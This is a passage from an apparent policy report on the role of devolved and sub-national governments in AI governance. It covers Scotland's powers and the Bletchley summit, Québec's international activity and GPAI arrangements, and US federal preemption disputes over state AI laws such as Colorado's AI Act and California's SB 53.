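The Act would barely affect a duty on health boards to test software before using it, because mutual recognition covers sale rather than use, and a health board would be acting as a customer.

Finally, the UK government can veto a bill. Under section 35 of the Scotland Act, the Scottish Secretary, a UK minister, can stop a bill from receiving royal assent if there are reasonable grounds to believe it is incompatible with an international obligation. According to the official notes, a minister has this power because UK courts do not generally rule on such obligations. Section 58 gives the UK minister a similar power over regulations made by Scottish ministers, as well as the power to order them to act. The hospital bill could conflict with an international obligation if it made foreign suppliers hand over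 their source code for testing, because the UK has signed trade agreements that restrict such demands, with exceptions.

The Bletchley Declaration is non-binding, so the UK government could not block a Scottish bill simply because it departed from the declaration. Ministers would have to use the ground in section 35 of the Scotland Act that covers bills that change the law on reserved matters and have an adverse effect on how it works. They first did so in January 2023, against a bill on legal gender recognition, and a Scottish court upheld the decision that December.

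The register and the testing duty would probably survive all three stages, and they would give health boards considerable influence over what companies offered them. A bill restricting Police Scotland's use of live facial recognition would get through more easily, since policing is devolved and no one would be selling anything to the public. It still could not change data protection law or special counter-terrorism powers.

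### Consent, meetings and the concordat

The UK Parliament could also legislate directly on AI in Scottish hospitals. The consent convention, often called the Sewel convention after the minister who announced it in 1998, restrains it from doing so. Since 2016 the Scotland Act has recognised that Westminster "will not normally legislate with regard to devolved matters" without the Scottish Parliament's consent, and Wales has a matching provision. The Supreme Court held in 2017 that this wording did not make the convention enforceable in court. Westminster passed the Internal Market Act even though the Scottish and Welsh parliaments had refused consent.

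The convention covers only bills, which is a more basic limit for international AI talks. The UK government therefore needs no consent from Edinburgh, Cardiff or Belfast to sign a treaty or agree a declaration, even one entirely about schools and hospitals.

In a separate concordat on international relations, the UK government undertakes to consult the devolved governments when forming its position on international negotiations that touch on devolved matters. The concordat dates from 1999, and the governments have since revised it. Devolved ministers and officials can also join UK delegations, where they are expected to support a single UK position under the lead UK minister. The concordat is "binding in honour only", so a government that believes another has broken it can complain but cannot sue.

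The UK government's conduct before Bletchley appears to fall short of the concordat. The declaration named health, education and justice, which are largely devolved in Scotland, and the recorded consultation came late. The government could reply that a declaration about frontier AI did not really concern devolved matters, or that the concordat was not meant to cover negotiations over a political text. The wording allows either argument, and no one outside the governments is responsible for settling the question.

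The system of ministerial meetings that began in 2022 has three levels: groups for single subjects, then committees for wider issues, then the council of heads of government. Any of the governments can raise a dispute and, if officials cannot settle it, take it up through the levels with help from a secretariat drawn from all of them. The process can end in a published report on the disagreement, but it cannot force the UK government to change its position. It also takes longer than the month between the refusal and the summit, so it would have been poorly suited to Lochhead's complaint about the guest list.

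### Devolved ministers in UK delegations

Before Brexit, devolved ministers regularly joined UK teams in Brussels, on fisheries and other subjects. In November 2008 the Welsh culture minister, Alun Ffred Jones, represented the UK at a meeting of EU ministers and addressed it in Welsh. Scottish and Welsh ministers also travelled with UK delegations to UN climate conferences in the 2010s. Their governments run much of the land, housing and transport policy that determines whether the UK meets its climate targets. They have a closely similar role in AI because they are responsible for hospitals and schools that use it.

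The climate conference in Glasgow in November 2021 is the nearest precedent for Bletchley, because the UK hosted both. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister, had no part in running the talks, but she attended, met foreign leaders and announced Scottish money for countries already suffering climate damage. The comparison is imperfect because tens of thousands of people went to Glasgow, so a First Minister could attend without taking anyone else's place.

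UK ministers became less relaxed about such contacts in 2023. James Cleverly, as Foreign Secretary, issued guidance on Scottish ministers' meetings abroad. Holyrood's *Talking diplomatically* reported that the Scottish Secretary, Alister Jack, told MPs the guidance "didn’t go down very well" with Angus Robertson, the Scottish minister for external affairs. Jack complained that Robertson discussed the constitution and foreign affairs with other governments. That December, Humza Yousaf, Sturgeon's successor, met the Turkish president at the climate conference in Dubai without a UK official present. David Cameron, who had replaced Cleverly, threatened to withdraw the Foreign Office's help with Scottish ministers' visits.

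The UK government was trying to restrict Scottish ministers' diplomacy at the time, which may help to explain why it did not invite them to the Bletchley summit. It was unlikely to seat one of them among 27 foreign governments while doing so, whatever the subject. But no published document connects the dispute to the guest list, and the UK government also left out the Welsh Government, which was not part of the dispute.

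There is no public evidence that a devolved minister attended the Seoul, Paris or New Delhi summits. Of the three, the UK co-hosted only Seoul. For Paris and New Delhi, the simplest way for a devolved minister to attend would have been as part of the UK delegation, because the UK government could have offered a place without asking the host for an extra seat.

### Scotland's AI strategies

The Scottish Government's interest has meanwhile shifted towards its own powers. Its first AI strategy, in 2021, was mostly about values, with a vision of "trustworthy, ethical and inclusive" AI. The second, published on 20 March 2026, seven weeks before a Scottish election, is more about money. Eunson (2026), in *Scotland a "serious global player" in capitalising on AI economy*, reported a forecast that AI could add £23 billion a year to the Scottish economy by 2035. Lochhead, by then minister for business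 and employment, signed the strategy's foreword with Deputy First Minister Kate Forbes.

The regulation chapter of *Scotland's Artificial Intelligence strategy 2026-2031* says Scottish ministers will lobby the UK government to put the OECD's five principles for trustworthy AI into law. By 2027 they will also review whether Scotland needs its own safeguards where AI affects devolved areas, and use the review to show "closer alignment with the EU AI Act". In 2023 Lochhead had argued from the premise that regulation was a matter for Westminster, but three years later his government was considering how much of it fell outside Westminster's remit.

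The practical case for following the EU is that Scottish firms want to sell there. The Scottish Government argues that when a country without binding AI rules trades with one that has them, its firms carry the heavier burden because they must prove their compliance to a foreign regulator. This is a fair point about exporters, but it mostly supports a change in UK law, because the AI Act is largely a product safety law. It places duties on companies before they put a system on the market, and Schedule 5 reserves those duties. Scotland could copy some of the Act's duties on the bodies that use high-risk systems, such as human oversight in schools, hospitals and police forces. That would bring its public sector closer to EU rules but would not change the rules for its software companies.

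The plan also includes a framework for the safe use of AI in health and social care by 2027, which needs no new law. It covers international work only briefly. The Scottish Government hopes to be working with other nations by 2031 "to assess and influence regulation", but the regulation chapter contains no plan to seek a place at AI summits.

### Burnham and the first ministers

After elections in May 2026, Rhun ap Iorwerth of Plaid Cymru became First Minister of Wales. John Swinney of the SNP remained First Minister of Scotland, and Michelle O'Neill of Sinn Féin already held the post in Northern Ireland, so nationalists held it in all three nations for the first time. In September the three leaders met in Cardiff to press the UK government on the constitution, according to Holyrood's *John Swinney meets nationalist leaders of Northern Ireland and Wales in Cardiff* (2026). Their governments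 are not quite a nationalist bloc, because Northern Ireland's First Minister shares the office equally with a unionist deputy.

Andy Burnham became Prime Minister in July after almost ten years as mayor of Greater Manchester. He said in a speech in Motherwell that as mayor he had "felt the same frustrations" as Scottish ministers about how Westminster treated them (Prime Minister's Office, *PM speech in Scotland*, 2026).

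Burnham's offer to the devolved governments, however, concerns a different kind of power. On 30 October he met Swinney, ap Iorwerth and representatives from Northern Ireland in Glasgow, at the first National Economic Council for the nations. The agenda was opportunities for young people, reindustrialisation and regional empowerment. *PM's message to Devolved Governments* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) summarises his view that devolution should go "deeper within nations", to cities and communities, rather than move more powers from one parliament to another. Burnham and Swinney agreed afterwards that officials from both governments would work together on the agenda topics. According to *PM meeting with First Minister of Scotland* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the UK government would separately consider other issues that Swinney had raised, but not a second independence referendum. Neither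 account lists those issues or mentions AI.

### The Manchester Compact and the delayed AI bill

Burnham's plans for AI are largely international. The UK takes over the presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, for 2027. In September he said that he would use it to broker a global agreement on AI, with Britain as an "honest broker", as Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reported. On 30 November he gave the agreement a name, the Manchester Compact, and four aims:

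- AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in.
- Developers should tell governments and the public about risks, and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks.
- AI should be a force for good, with uses in science and medicine, and out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham also announced a new Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. The announcement (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026) gives the devolved governments no role in either the Compact or the committee, and there is no public evidence that the UK government has offered them one. Cabinet committees normally consist of UK ministers, so a Scottish or Welsh minister would need a special invitation. It is not clear whether any of the three governments has asked.

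As in 2023, the companies have had more direct access. In the days around the announcement, Burnham spoke to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind and planned a call with the head of OpenAI. According to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026), he told MPs that his intervention came from such conversations and from advice by the AI Security Institute, the UK's testing body.

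The case for involving the devolved governments in the Compact is mixed. The first three aims concern frontier developers, where the devolved governments have little power or expertise. The fourth covers medicine, and health services in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are devolved. The domestic measures Burnham announced alongside the Compact affect devolved services more directly. They include £500 million for testing frontier AI, for cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, and a bill with tougher cyber security rules for services such as health and water. Consulting the devolved governments on these measures would be easy to justify even if their ministers took no part in the G20.

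As G20 president, the UK will also control more of the arrangements than it did in Paris or New Delhi. It will invite guests from outside the G20 and run the preparatory meetings, so including devolved ministers in the UK team would again be mainly a domestic decision. A shortage of seats would be a weaker reason to leave them out than it was at Bletchley, because the meetings will be spread over a year rather than two days.

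In July 2024, the new Labour government announced legislation to place requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. It had not introduced a bill by December 2026, and Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported that the government now wanted international agreement first. The delay holds up the Scottish Government's main request, which is to give the OECD principles statutory force across the UK.

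The order of events also weakens the devolved governments' position. If the UK agrees the Compact and then writes a bill to match, ministers will have settled the main principles before the consent convention applies. The Scottish Parliament could refuse consent for any parts of the bill on devolved matters, but it would be objecting to terms that the UK had already urged on other countries. The Scottish Government would have more influence now, while the text can still change. Some of the drafting is expected soon, as the AI Security Institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

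## Québec at the 2025 Paris summit

Mathieu Lacombe, Québec's culture minister, was in Paris for the AI Action Summit in February 2025. The *Rapport de mission* of Québec's Ministère de la Culture et des Communications lists "participation" in the summit among the results of his trip to Paris and Brussels with three staff. It does not say who invited him, which sessions he attended or whether he spoke.

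### In what capacity Lacombe attended

France may have invited Lacombe directly, the Canadian government may have included him in its delegation, or he may only have attended a side event. The published evidence does not show which of these happened.

The trip was mainly about culture. The Cabinet du ministre de la Culture et des Communications' *Mission à Paris et à Bruxelles* (2025) gives its aim as promoting "discoverability", meaning how easily people come across French-language works online. The summit was one item on a programme that also included meetings with UNESCO and the broadcaster TV5. The office's later account, *Mission réussie en France et en Belgique pour la découvrabilité des contenus* (2025), reports that discussions at the summit covered the problems facing the cultural sector and the need for AI systems that take proper account of different languages and cultures. It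 mentions a speech by Lacombe at UNESCO but none at the summit.

Québec law requires the provincial cabinet to appoint and mandate any official delegation to an international meeting. The cabinet did so for the UNESCO committee that met in Paris the same week, where Lacombe led a delegation of six under the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 116-2025* (2025). There seems to be no such decree for the AI summit. If there was none, Lacombe attended as a visiting minister, without a formal mandate to present Québec's position.

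Québec also tends to publicize its invitations. The Délégation générale du Québec à Londres noted in its *Sommaire des activités stratégiques 2025* that Québec was the only federated state invited to an International Energy Agency summit. Lacombe's office made no similar claim about the AI summit.

It was also easy to take part in the Paris summit without joining the leaders' session. France Diplomatie describes almost a week of events, with science days, a cultural weekend, the meeting at the Grand Palais, side events and a business day. The summit statement carried by CNW (2025) lists companies, researchers and civil society among the participants. Lacombe had little time to attend the leaders' session, because the UNESCO committee he addressed opened the same day, 11 February.

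This evidence fits a French invitation to discussions about culture better than a seat in Canada's delegation, but that is only an interpretation.

Lacombe was working closely with the French culture minister, Rachida Dati, that week. The French consulate in Québec had also held an event on AI and French-language culture on 3 February, timed to precede the summit, according to ULaval Nouvelles' *L'influence de l'intelligence artificielle sur la culture francophone* (2025).

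### Trudeau's delegation and signature

Justin Trudeau, then Prime Minister, represented Canada. He signed the summit statement, chaired a roundtable on energy and infrastructure for AI and met more than a dozen chief executives, according to the Prime Minister of Canada's account, which does not mention Québec. BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation* does not mention Québec either. It names the AI company Cohere and the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research as members of the Canadian delegation.

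Trudeau signed the statement for all of Canada, and Québec did not sign separately. Lacombe had come to promote linguistic diversity, and the statement includes it among the things that AI governance should respect. This is weak evidence of his influence, because France hosted the summit and has the same interest.

Lacombe got something more specific the next day, 12 February, when he and Dati launched a joint strategy for 2025–2030. *La France et le Québec lancent la Stratégie France-Québec 2025-2030* (Cabinet du ministre de la Culture et des Communications, 2025) presents the strategy as a response to generative AI and the spread of synthetic content, among other changes. The two governments plan to develop ways of labelling synthetic content, train people who work in culture and persuade other French-speaking governments to join the effort. Québec negotiated the strategy directly with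 France and did not need a place at the summit to do so.

### The Labour Conventions ruling

Québec's freedom to act abroad comes in good part from a dispute about working hours. In 1935 the Canadian Parliament passed three laws on weekly rest, minimum wages and the length of the working day to implement International Labour Organization conventions. The provinces had jurisdiction over employment in most industries, but the federal government argued that it could legislate because Canada had ratified the conventions and had to honour them.

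The Supreme Court of Canada split evenly, and in 1937 the Privy Council in London ruled against the federal government. Canada's constitution let Parliament carry out treaties that bound Canada as part of the British Empire, but Canada had joined these conventions in its own right. The judges held that such treaties did not change the division of powers, which Lord Atkin's judgment compared to the "watertight compartments" of a ship. Canada's growing independence had therefore left Parliament with less power to carry out treaties than it had under the Empire.

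Any province can decline to pass the laws that such a treaty requires, so the federal government usually seeks provincial support before ratifying one.

The ruling does not make AI a provincial subject, because Parliament could use its powers over criminal law, banking and trade between provinces to regulate AI developers with or without a treaty. The provinces' strongest claims are over hospitals, schools and most private contracts. The ruling concerns only how treaties are carried out, so it gave the provinces no right to negotiate or sign them.

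### The Gérin-Lajoie doctrine and Ottawa's objections

Paul Gérin-Lajoie, Québec's deputy premier and education minister, argued in a speech to foreign consuls in Montréal in April 1965 that if only Québec could carry out an agreement on education, Québec should also be able to negotiate it. Québec governments of every party have since followed this doctrine. The Ministère des Relations internationales et de la Francophonie's *Politique internationale du Québec* (2026) summarises it as meaning that whatever falls within Québec's powers at home does so everywhere.

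The federal government rejected the doctrine within days. Paul Martin, the external affairs minister, replied that Canada had a single international personality and that only the federal government could make treaties. In a 1968 white paper, the government argued that if provinces could make treaties independently, Canada would be less a state than an association of sovereign powers. It also feared that foreign governments would exploit differences between Ottawa and the provinces. It offered the provinces places in Canadian delegations and the option of making agreements with foreign governments under federal cover.

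Belgium's regions conclude treaties and Belgium is still a state, so the objection about sovereignty is overstated. The worry about divided foreign policy is more serious, and AI makes it worse, because a provincial hospital, a federally regulated bank and the army may all use the same model. Letting each government conduct foreign policy in its own areas of jurisdiction therefore works better for university degrees than for AI.

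The courts have never decided whether a province can make a treaty, and Québec and the federal government have avoided the question. Québec calls its agreements *ententes* and has concluded many, on matters such as social security, driving licences and the link between its carbon market and California's. The federal government generally tolerates them as long as nobody treats them as treaties between sovereign states.

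Québec's 2026 policy goes beyond Gérin-Lajoie's 1965 argument. Under it, the province will now speak on any international question that affects its prosperity, culture or territory, even outside its legislative powers. This would let Québec take a position on frontier AI and national security. But Gérin-Lajoie's argument does not support this, because it depended on Québec being the government that would have to carry out an international agreement.

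### France, La Francophonie and UNESCO

The Québec government has dealt directly with France since 1961. The two signed an agreement on education in 1965, Québec's first with a foreign government, and since 1977 their prime ministers have normally met every two years. By March 2025 Québec had 34 offices in 19 countries, including three in Paris, according to the Ministère des Relations internationales et de la Francophonie's *Rapport annuel de gestion 2024-2025* (2025).

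A Québec minister had attended an AI meeting in Paris before Lacombe did in 2025. In October 2019 Éric Caire, the minister for digital government, took part in the Global Forum on AI for Humanity, which President Macron had initiated. He also met senior French officials responsible for data protection and national security (Cabinet du ministre délégué à la Transformation numérique gouvernementale, *Mission à Paris du ministre délégué à la Transformation numérique gouvernementale*, 2019).

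Québec has its own seat in La Francophonie. It joined the organisation's forerunner in 1971 as a "participating government", on terms agreed with Ottawa. The leaders' summits began only in 1986, after Québec and the federal government settled how the province would take part. When France hosted the summit in October 2024, Québec sent an official delegation under *Décret 1445-2024* (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2024).

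A 2006 agreement with the federal government gives Québec its own representative within Canada's delegation to UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture. The representative can speak to complement Canada's position, but Canada casts the vote. If the two governments cannot agree, Québec decides for itself whether to carry out a measure in areas under its jurisdiction. Lacombe spoke under this agreement, with a formal mandate from his cabinet, when he addressed more than 400 delegates at UNESCO in the week of the AI summit, but he had nothing comparable at the Grand Palais.

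### The Montréal centre and the Global Partnership on AI

Québec had already used the UNESCO agreement as a model for AI. Canada and France led the creation of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), a forum of governments and experts that began in June 2020 with fifteen founding members. Two centres, in Montréal and Paris, supported its experts.

Québec had wanted an international AI organisation in Montréal for some time, and in March 2018 it offered C$5 million to create or attract one. The federal government later committed up to C$10 million over five years. The two governments announced the Montréal centre in September 2019 (Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada, *Le gouvernement du Canada et le gouvernement du Québec annoncent la création*). Montréal International, an agency that brings investment and organisations to the city, set up the centre,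 which is known by its French initials, CEIMIA. It opened in June 2020 and covered responsible AI and data governance, while Paris covered the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation.

In return, Québec got a written role in Canada's work at GPAI. The Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 959-2019* (2019) approved a protocol with the federal government. The protocol provided for a side arrangement on costs and the number of Québec representatives in the partnership's groups, and the decree exempted that arrangement from the usual requirement of cabinet approval. According to Innovation, Sciences et Développement économique Canada's *Les gouvernements du Canada et du Québec et la communauté internationale s'unissent* (2020), the province could put forward scientific views, recommend experts for working groups and take part in activities, all within the Canadian representation.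 The other provinces were promised only close relations with the two governments.

Nadine Girault, Québec's international relations minister, called this a "special status" that would let the government make its voice heard. The French digital minister, Cédric O, described it more narrowly, welcoming Québec's participation "within the Canadian representation" (Cabinet de la ministre des Relations internationales et de la Francophonie, *Le Québec et la France, partenaires stratégiques en intelligence artificielle*, 2020). O's wording is closer to the terms of the protocol. Québec could influence which experts GPAI heard, but it was not a member, and GPAI produced research and advice rather than rules.

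Québec continued to use the arrangement, sending official delegations to the GPAI summits of 2022 (Gazette officielle du Québec, *Décret 1737-2022*), 2023 and 2024. The delegation to Delhi in December 2023 was a single adviser (Gazette officielle du Québec, 2023), and the delegation to Belgrade a year later was a single attaché from the Paris office (Gazette officielle du Québec, *Décret 1708-2024*, 2024). Each had "full powers" to assert Québec's interests. Those powers cover what the official may do on Québec's behalf, but they do not oblige the meeting to let the official speak.

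In July 2024 GPAI merged its work with the AI programme of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that already housed its secretariat. GPAI kept its name, and Québec still took part afterwards, as the Belgrade delegation shows. CEIMIA is a separate non-profit, so the merger did not close it. But the OECD has a large AI staff, which leaves less need for a support centre in Montréal. The original federal commitment also ran for only five years from the centre's opening, to about mid-2025. The centre's long-term role is unclear.

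GPAI ministers also met in Paris during the summit week, and Trudeau attended their closing ceremony. The ministers' meeting was the only AI meeting there for which Québec had a written agreement with Ottawa, though Lacombe's office did not mention it.

### Rights, agreements and invitations

Québec's various positions are not equally secure.

| What Québec can do | Basis | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|
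| Decline to carry out a treaty on a provincial subject | The constitution, as interpreted in 1937 | The Supreme Court, by overruling the decision, or a constitutional amendment |
| Sit in La Francophonie under its own name | The organisation's rules and an understanding with Ottawa | The member governments |
| Speak at UNESCO within Canada's delegation | The 2006 agreement | Either government |
| Take part in GPAI within Canada's representation | The protocol approved in 2019 | Either government |
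| Attend an AI summit | An invitation, or a place in the national delegation | The host or Ottawa |

Only the power to decline is a constitutional right, and it protects Québec's lawmaking without giving the province a say in international bodies. The agreements on UNESCO and GPAI are less secure in law, but a federal government that cancelled them would lose political support in Québec. They also mean that the province does not have to ask again before each meeting, as Scottish ministers had to in 2023.

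None of these agreements covers the AI summits, which have no permanent membership or secretariat, so Québec's access depends on the host. France shares Québec's language and has dealt with it directly for more than sixty years, while the UK had no such reason to invite it to Bletchley. France still left Québec off the list of endorsers of the Paris statement.

### Federal AI policy and the provinces

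The Canadian federal government's main attempt at an AI law, Bill C-27, lapsed in January 2025, when Trudeau announced his resignation and Parliament's session ended. The bill would have replaced Canada's privacy law for businesses and created duties for companies whose "high-impact" AI systems were part of international or interprovincial trade.

Québec's objections to federal privacy law are much older than the bill. The province has had its own privacy law for businesses since the 1990s. The federal government passed one in 2000 that also covered commerce within provinces, but allowed the federal cabinet to exempt provinces with similar laws. Québec got its exemption in 2003. A month later it still asked its Court of Appeal to find the federal law unconstitutional, but the case never reached a judgment. Québec was concerned partly because the exemption was a federal decision, which a later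 cabinet could reverse.

The same issue came back with Bill C-27, when members of the Bloc Québécois, a party that runs only in Québec, pressed in the federal Parliament for assurances that the province's law would still apply. Québec had strengthened that law by then. Since September 2023, people in Québec have had the right to know when a business or public body has made a decision about them solely by automated means, to ask for the reasons and to put their case to a member of staff. In February 2024, the province's innovation council also recommended a framework law on AI.

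Lacombe had objected to a related federal bill on online streaming. In February 2023 he asked for a requirement to consult Québec before federal regulators set rules affecting its culture. Parliament passed the bill that April without this requirement.

After the 2025 election, Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Evan Solomon as Canada's first minister for AI. Solomon put a national strategy ahead of a new general AI law. That autumn, his department held a month-long public consultation and appointed a task force from business, universities and civil society. The task force included people from Québec companies but no representatives of provincial governments. In February 2026, Solomon told a parliamentary committee that he was preparing the strategy almost two years early, with "AI for all" as its guiding principle, according to the transcript from Publications du gouvernement du Canada.

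Provinces have other channels for raising AI with the federal government, including regular meetings of federal, provincial and territorial ministers, but these do not give them a veto over federal strategy. The group responsible for digital trust and cyber security met in Newfoundland in September 2024, and the Gazette officielle du Québec's *Décret 1409-2024* (2024) appointed Québec's official delegation.

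Québec has more leverage over treaties. On 11 February 2025, while Lacombe was in Paris, Canada signed the AI Convention there. BetaKit reported that the federal government said it had sought views from experts, Indigenous groups and the public. The government did not mention the provinces, though officials may have talked privately. In its 2026 policy, Québec complains that Ottawa does not always admit provinces to negotiations on treaties they will have to carry out. It cites Canada's trade agreement with the EU, where provincial negotiators took part, as a model.

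In the same policy, Québec reserves the right not to declare itself bound by a federal agreement, or not to carry it out, if it considers the consultation inadequate or the result contrary to its interests. Under the 1937 ruling, Québec can refuse to pass laws implementing the AI Convention in its hospitals and schools. But it cannot release Canada from the treaty, so a refusal after ratification could leave the federal government answerable for a breach it had no power to correct by legislation. The federal government therefore has a practical reason to consult Québec before ratifying, though it had none before signing the Paris statement.

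## US states and the fight over federal preemption

Canada's constitution protects Québec's power over schools and hospitals even when Ottawa signs a treaty. US states have no such protection on AI, because Congress's power over interstate commerce extends to AI models. Since May 2025, the White House, the technology industry and members of both parties in Congress have sought a federal statute that would override state AI laws. Congress had not passed one by early December 2026. The dispute is over who makes AI law within the US and has little to do with whether states have a voice in international talks.

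### Three kinds of preemption

Preemption rests on the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and takes three forms.

- Express preemption: Congress writes into a statute which state laws it is displacing. In 1978, for example, it barred the states from regulating airlines' prices, routes and services.
- Conflict preemption: Congress has not mentioned state law, but a company cannot obey both sets of rules, or the state rule obstructs what Congress wanted. In 2000 the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that accused Honda of negligence for not fitting an airbag, because federal regulators had wanted manufacturers to choose among several kinds of restraint.
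- Field preemption: federal rules cover a subject so thoroughly that they leave no room for state rules, even ones that agree with them. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law on the registration of immigrants for this reason.

Conflict and field preemption both depend on existing federal rules, and very few of those apply to developers of AI models. State laws on these developers therefore have little to conflict with, so supporters of a single national rule want Congress to pass an express preemption clause.

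Congress has to word a preemption statute carefully. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court struck down a federal law that stopped states from legalising sports betting, because Congress may regulate people and companies but not give orders to state legislatures. A statute that barred states from regulating AI, without setting any federal rules for AI companies, would face the same objection. It might survive, because the court accepted in *Murphy* that the Airline Deregulation Act in effect gave airlines a right to be free of state regulation, and Congress could try to give AI developers a similar right.

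### Two failed attempts in 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state laws that regulate AI, as part of a large tax and spending bill. The Senate took up the bill under a procedure that requires only a simple majority but excludes provisions with no real connection to the budget. Senators therefore rewrote the moratorium as a condition of receiving federal broadband money and later cut it to five years, CIO Dive reported.

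Seventeen of the 27 Republican governors asked the Republican leaders of both chambers to remove the moratorium. In a letter published by the Republican Governors Association, they cited Utah, which requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI, as an example of what a moratorium would endanger. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, had negotiated the five-year version but abandoned it, partly out of concern for state laws protecting children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main backer in the Senate, voted with the majority once it was lost.

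Republican leaders tried again in November to pass preemption through the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated proposals because Congress passes it every year. President Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" instead of fifty state regimes (Jung 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). On 25 November a bipartisan group of 36 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing preemption, and the leaders left it out of the bill.

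### The executive order of December 2025

Trump then acted without Congress, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. An executive order instructs federal departments and agencies. The president's authority has to come from the Constitution or a statute, and neither gives the president a general power to cancel state laws.

*Medellín v. Texas* (2008), which came out of the same series of consular disputes as LaGrand, shows how firm this limit is. President George W. Bush had directed state courts to comply with a judgment of the International Court of Justice, even where their own procedural rules stood in the way. The Supreme Court held that he had no power to do so. A president trying to displace state law with only an AI policy would have a weaker case than Bush, who had an international judgment to support him.

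The order relies on lawsuits and money. It directed the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and it made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of a federal broadband programme, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Those states would lose the money left over after paying to build their networks. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had already proposed steering federal funding away from states with burdensome AI rules, as National Law Review noted.

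Conditions on federal money are lawful only if they are clear when a state accepts the money, relate to the programme's purpose and leave the state a real choice. When Congress created the broadband programme in 2021, it did not make AI policy one of the conditions. A state that lost money because of its AI law would therefore have a good argument that the administration had invented a condition without authority. But the case might take years, and a governor who needs the money may prefer to change the law.

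The lawsuits cannot rely on a federal AI statute because none exists. Federal lawyers can argue that a state is regulating commerce beyond its borders, but the Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California law restricting the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though nearly all the pork sold there came from other states. They can also argue that requiring companies to publish safety information compels speech in violation of the First Amendment.

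A third argument relies on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency. On 1 July 2026 it voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be "impliedly preempted" where it conflicts with federal regulation. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC is probably right about the statement itself, because policy statements lack the force of law. The FTC could still persuade a court that a statute it enforces conflicts with a particular state rule.

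State officials objected to the order as soon as Trump signed it. In NASCIO's *Joint Statement on the Presidential Executive Order*, five national bodies, including those for state legislatures and mayors, complained that the order created uncertainty about federal funding and ignored "repeated calls for partnership".

### Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's 2024 law required companies that made or used AI for important decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to avoid discrimination. The executive order singled out the law, suggesting it might force AI models to give false results. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the law, and the Justice Department intervened on its side.

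No court ruled on the law. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on giving people notice. In EPIC's view, the replacement removes many of the safety and testing requirements, Broadband Breakfast reported.

It is hard to say how much the federal government contributed to this result. Polis had signed the original law with open misgivings in 2024, and the legislature had already postponed it once, so Colorado might well have rewritten it anyway. The suit must have added to the pressure. It ended without testing the administration's legal arguments, so other states have little idea how their own laws would do in court.

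### The federal bills of 2026

On 20 March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". According to the National Governors Association's *In Summary*, the framework would leave the states some authority over the siting of infrastructure, state governments' own use of AI, and generally applicable laws, such as fraud law, that are not specific to AI. The framework would also not preempt general state laws protecting children.

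In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. It combined federal duties on frontier developers with a three-year bar on state laws aimed at model development, but states could still regulate how people used AI. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* lists the federal duties as transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protection and checks by independent organisations.

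Even people who liked those duties objected to preempting state law in exchange for them. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it "net-negative as written" because it displaced too much state law. In Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group objected that the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

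On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the proposal, joining two more members from each party to introduce the part on frontier AI as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026)). Large developers would have to publish a safety framework and pay for an annual audit, and the largest would also have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting.

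Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had meanwhile been circulating its own draft bill in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. The draft would not have required evaluators to have a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also have overridden some state laws. The company accepted that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

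On 19 November, Trahan published a new outline that calls for "floor preemption". The federal law would override weaker state laws but leave in force those that protect people more than it does.

### What would remain of California's SB 53

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

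- Large developers must publish a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must follow it. A catastrophic risk is broadly one of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.
- Large developers must send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally.
- All covered developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model.
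- All covered developers must tell the state about a critical safety incident within 15 days, or alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.
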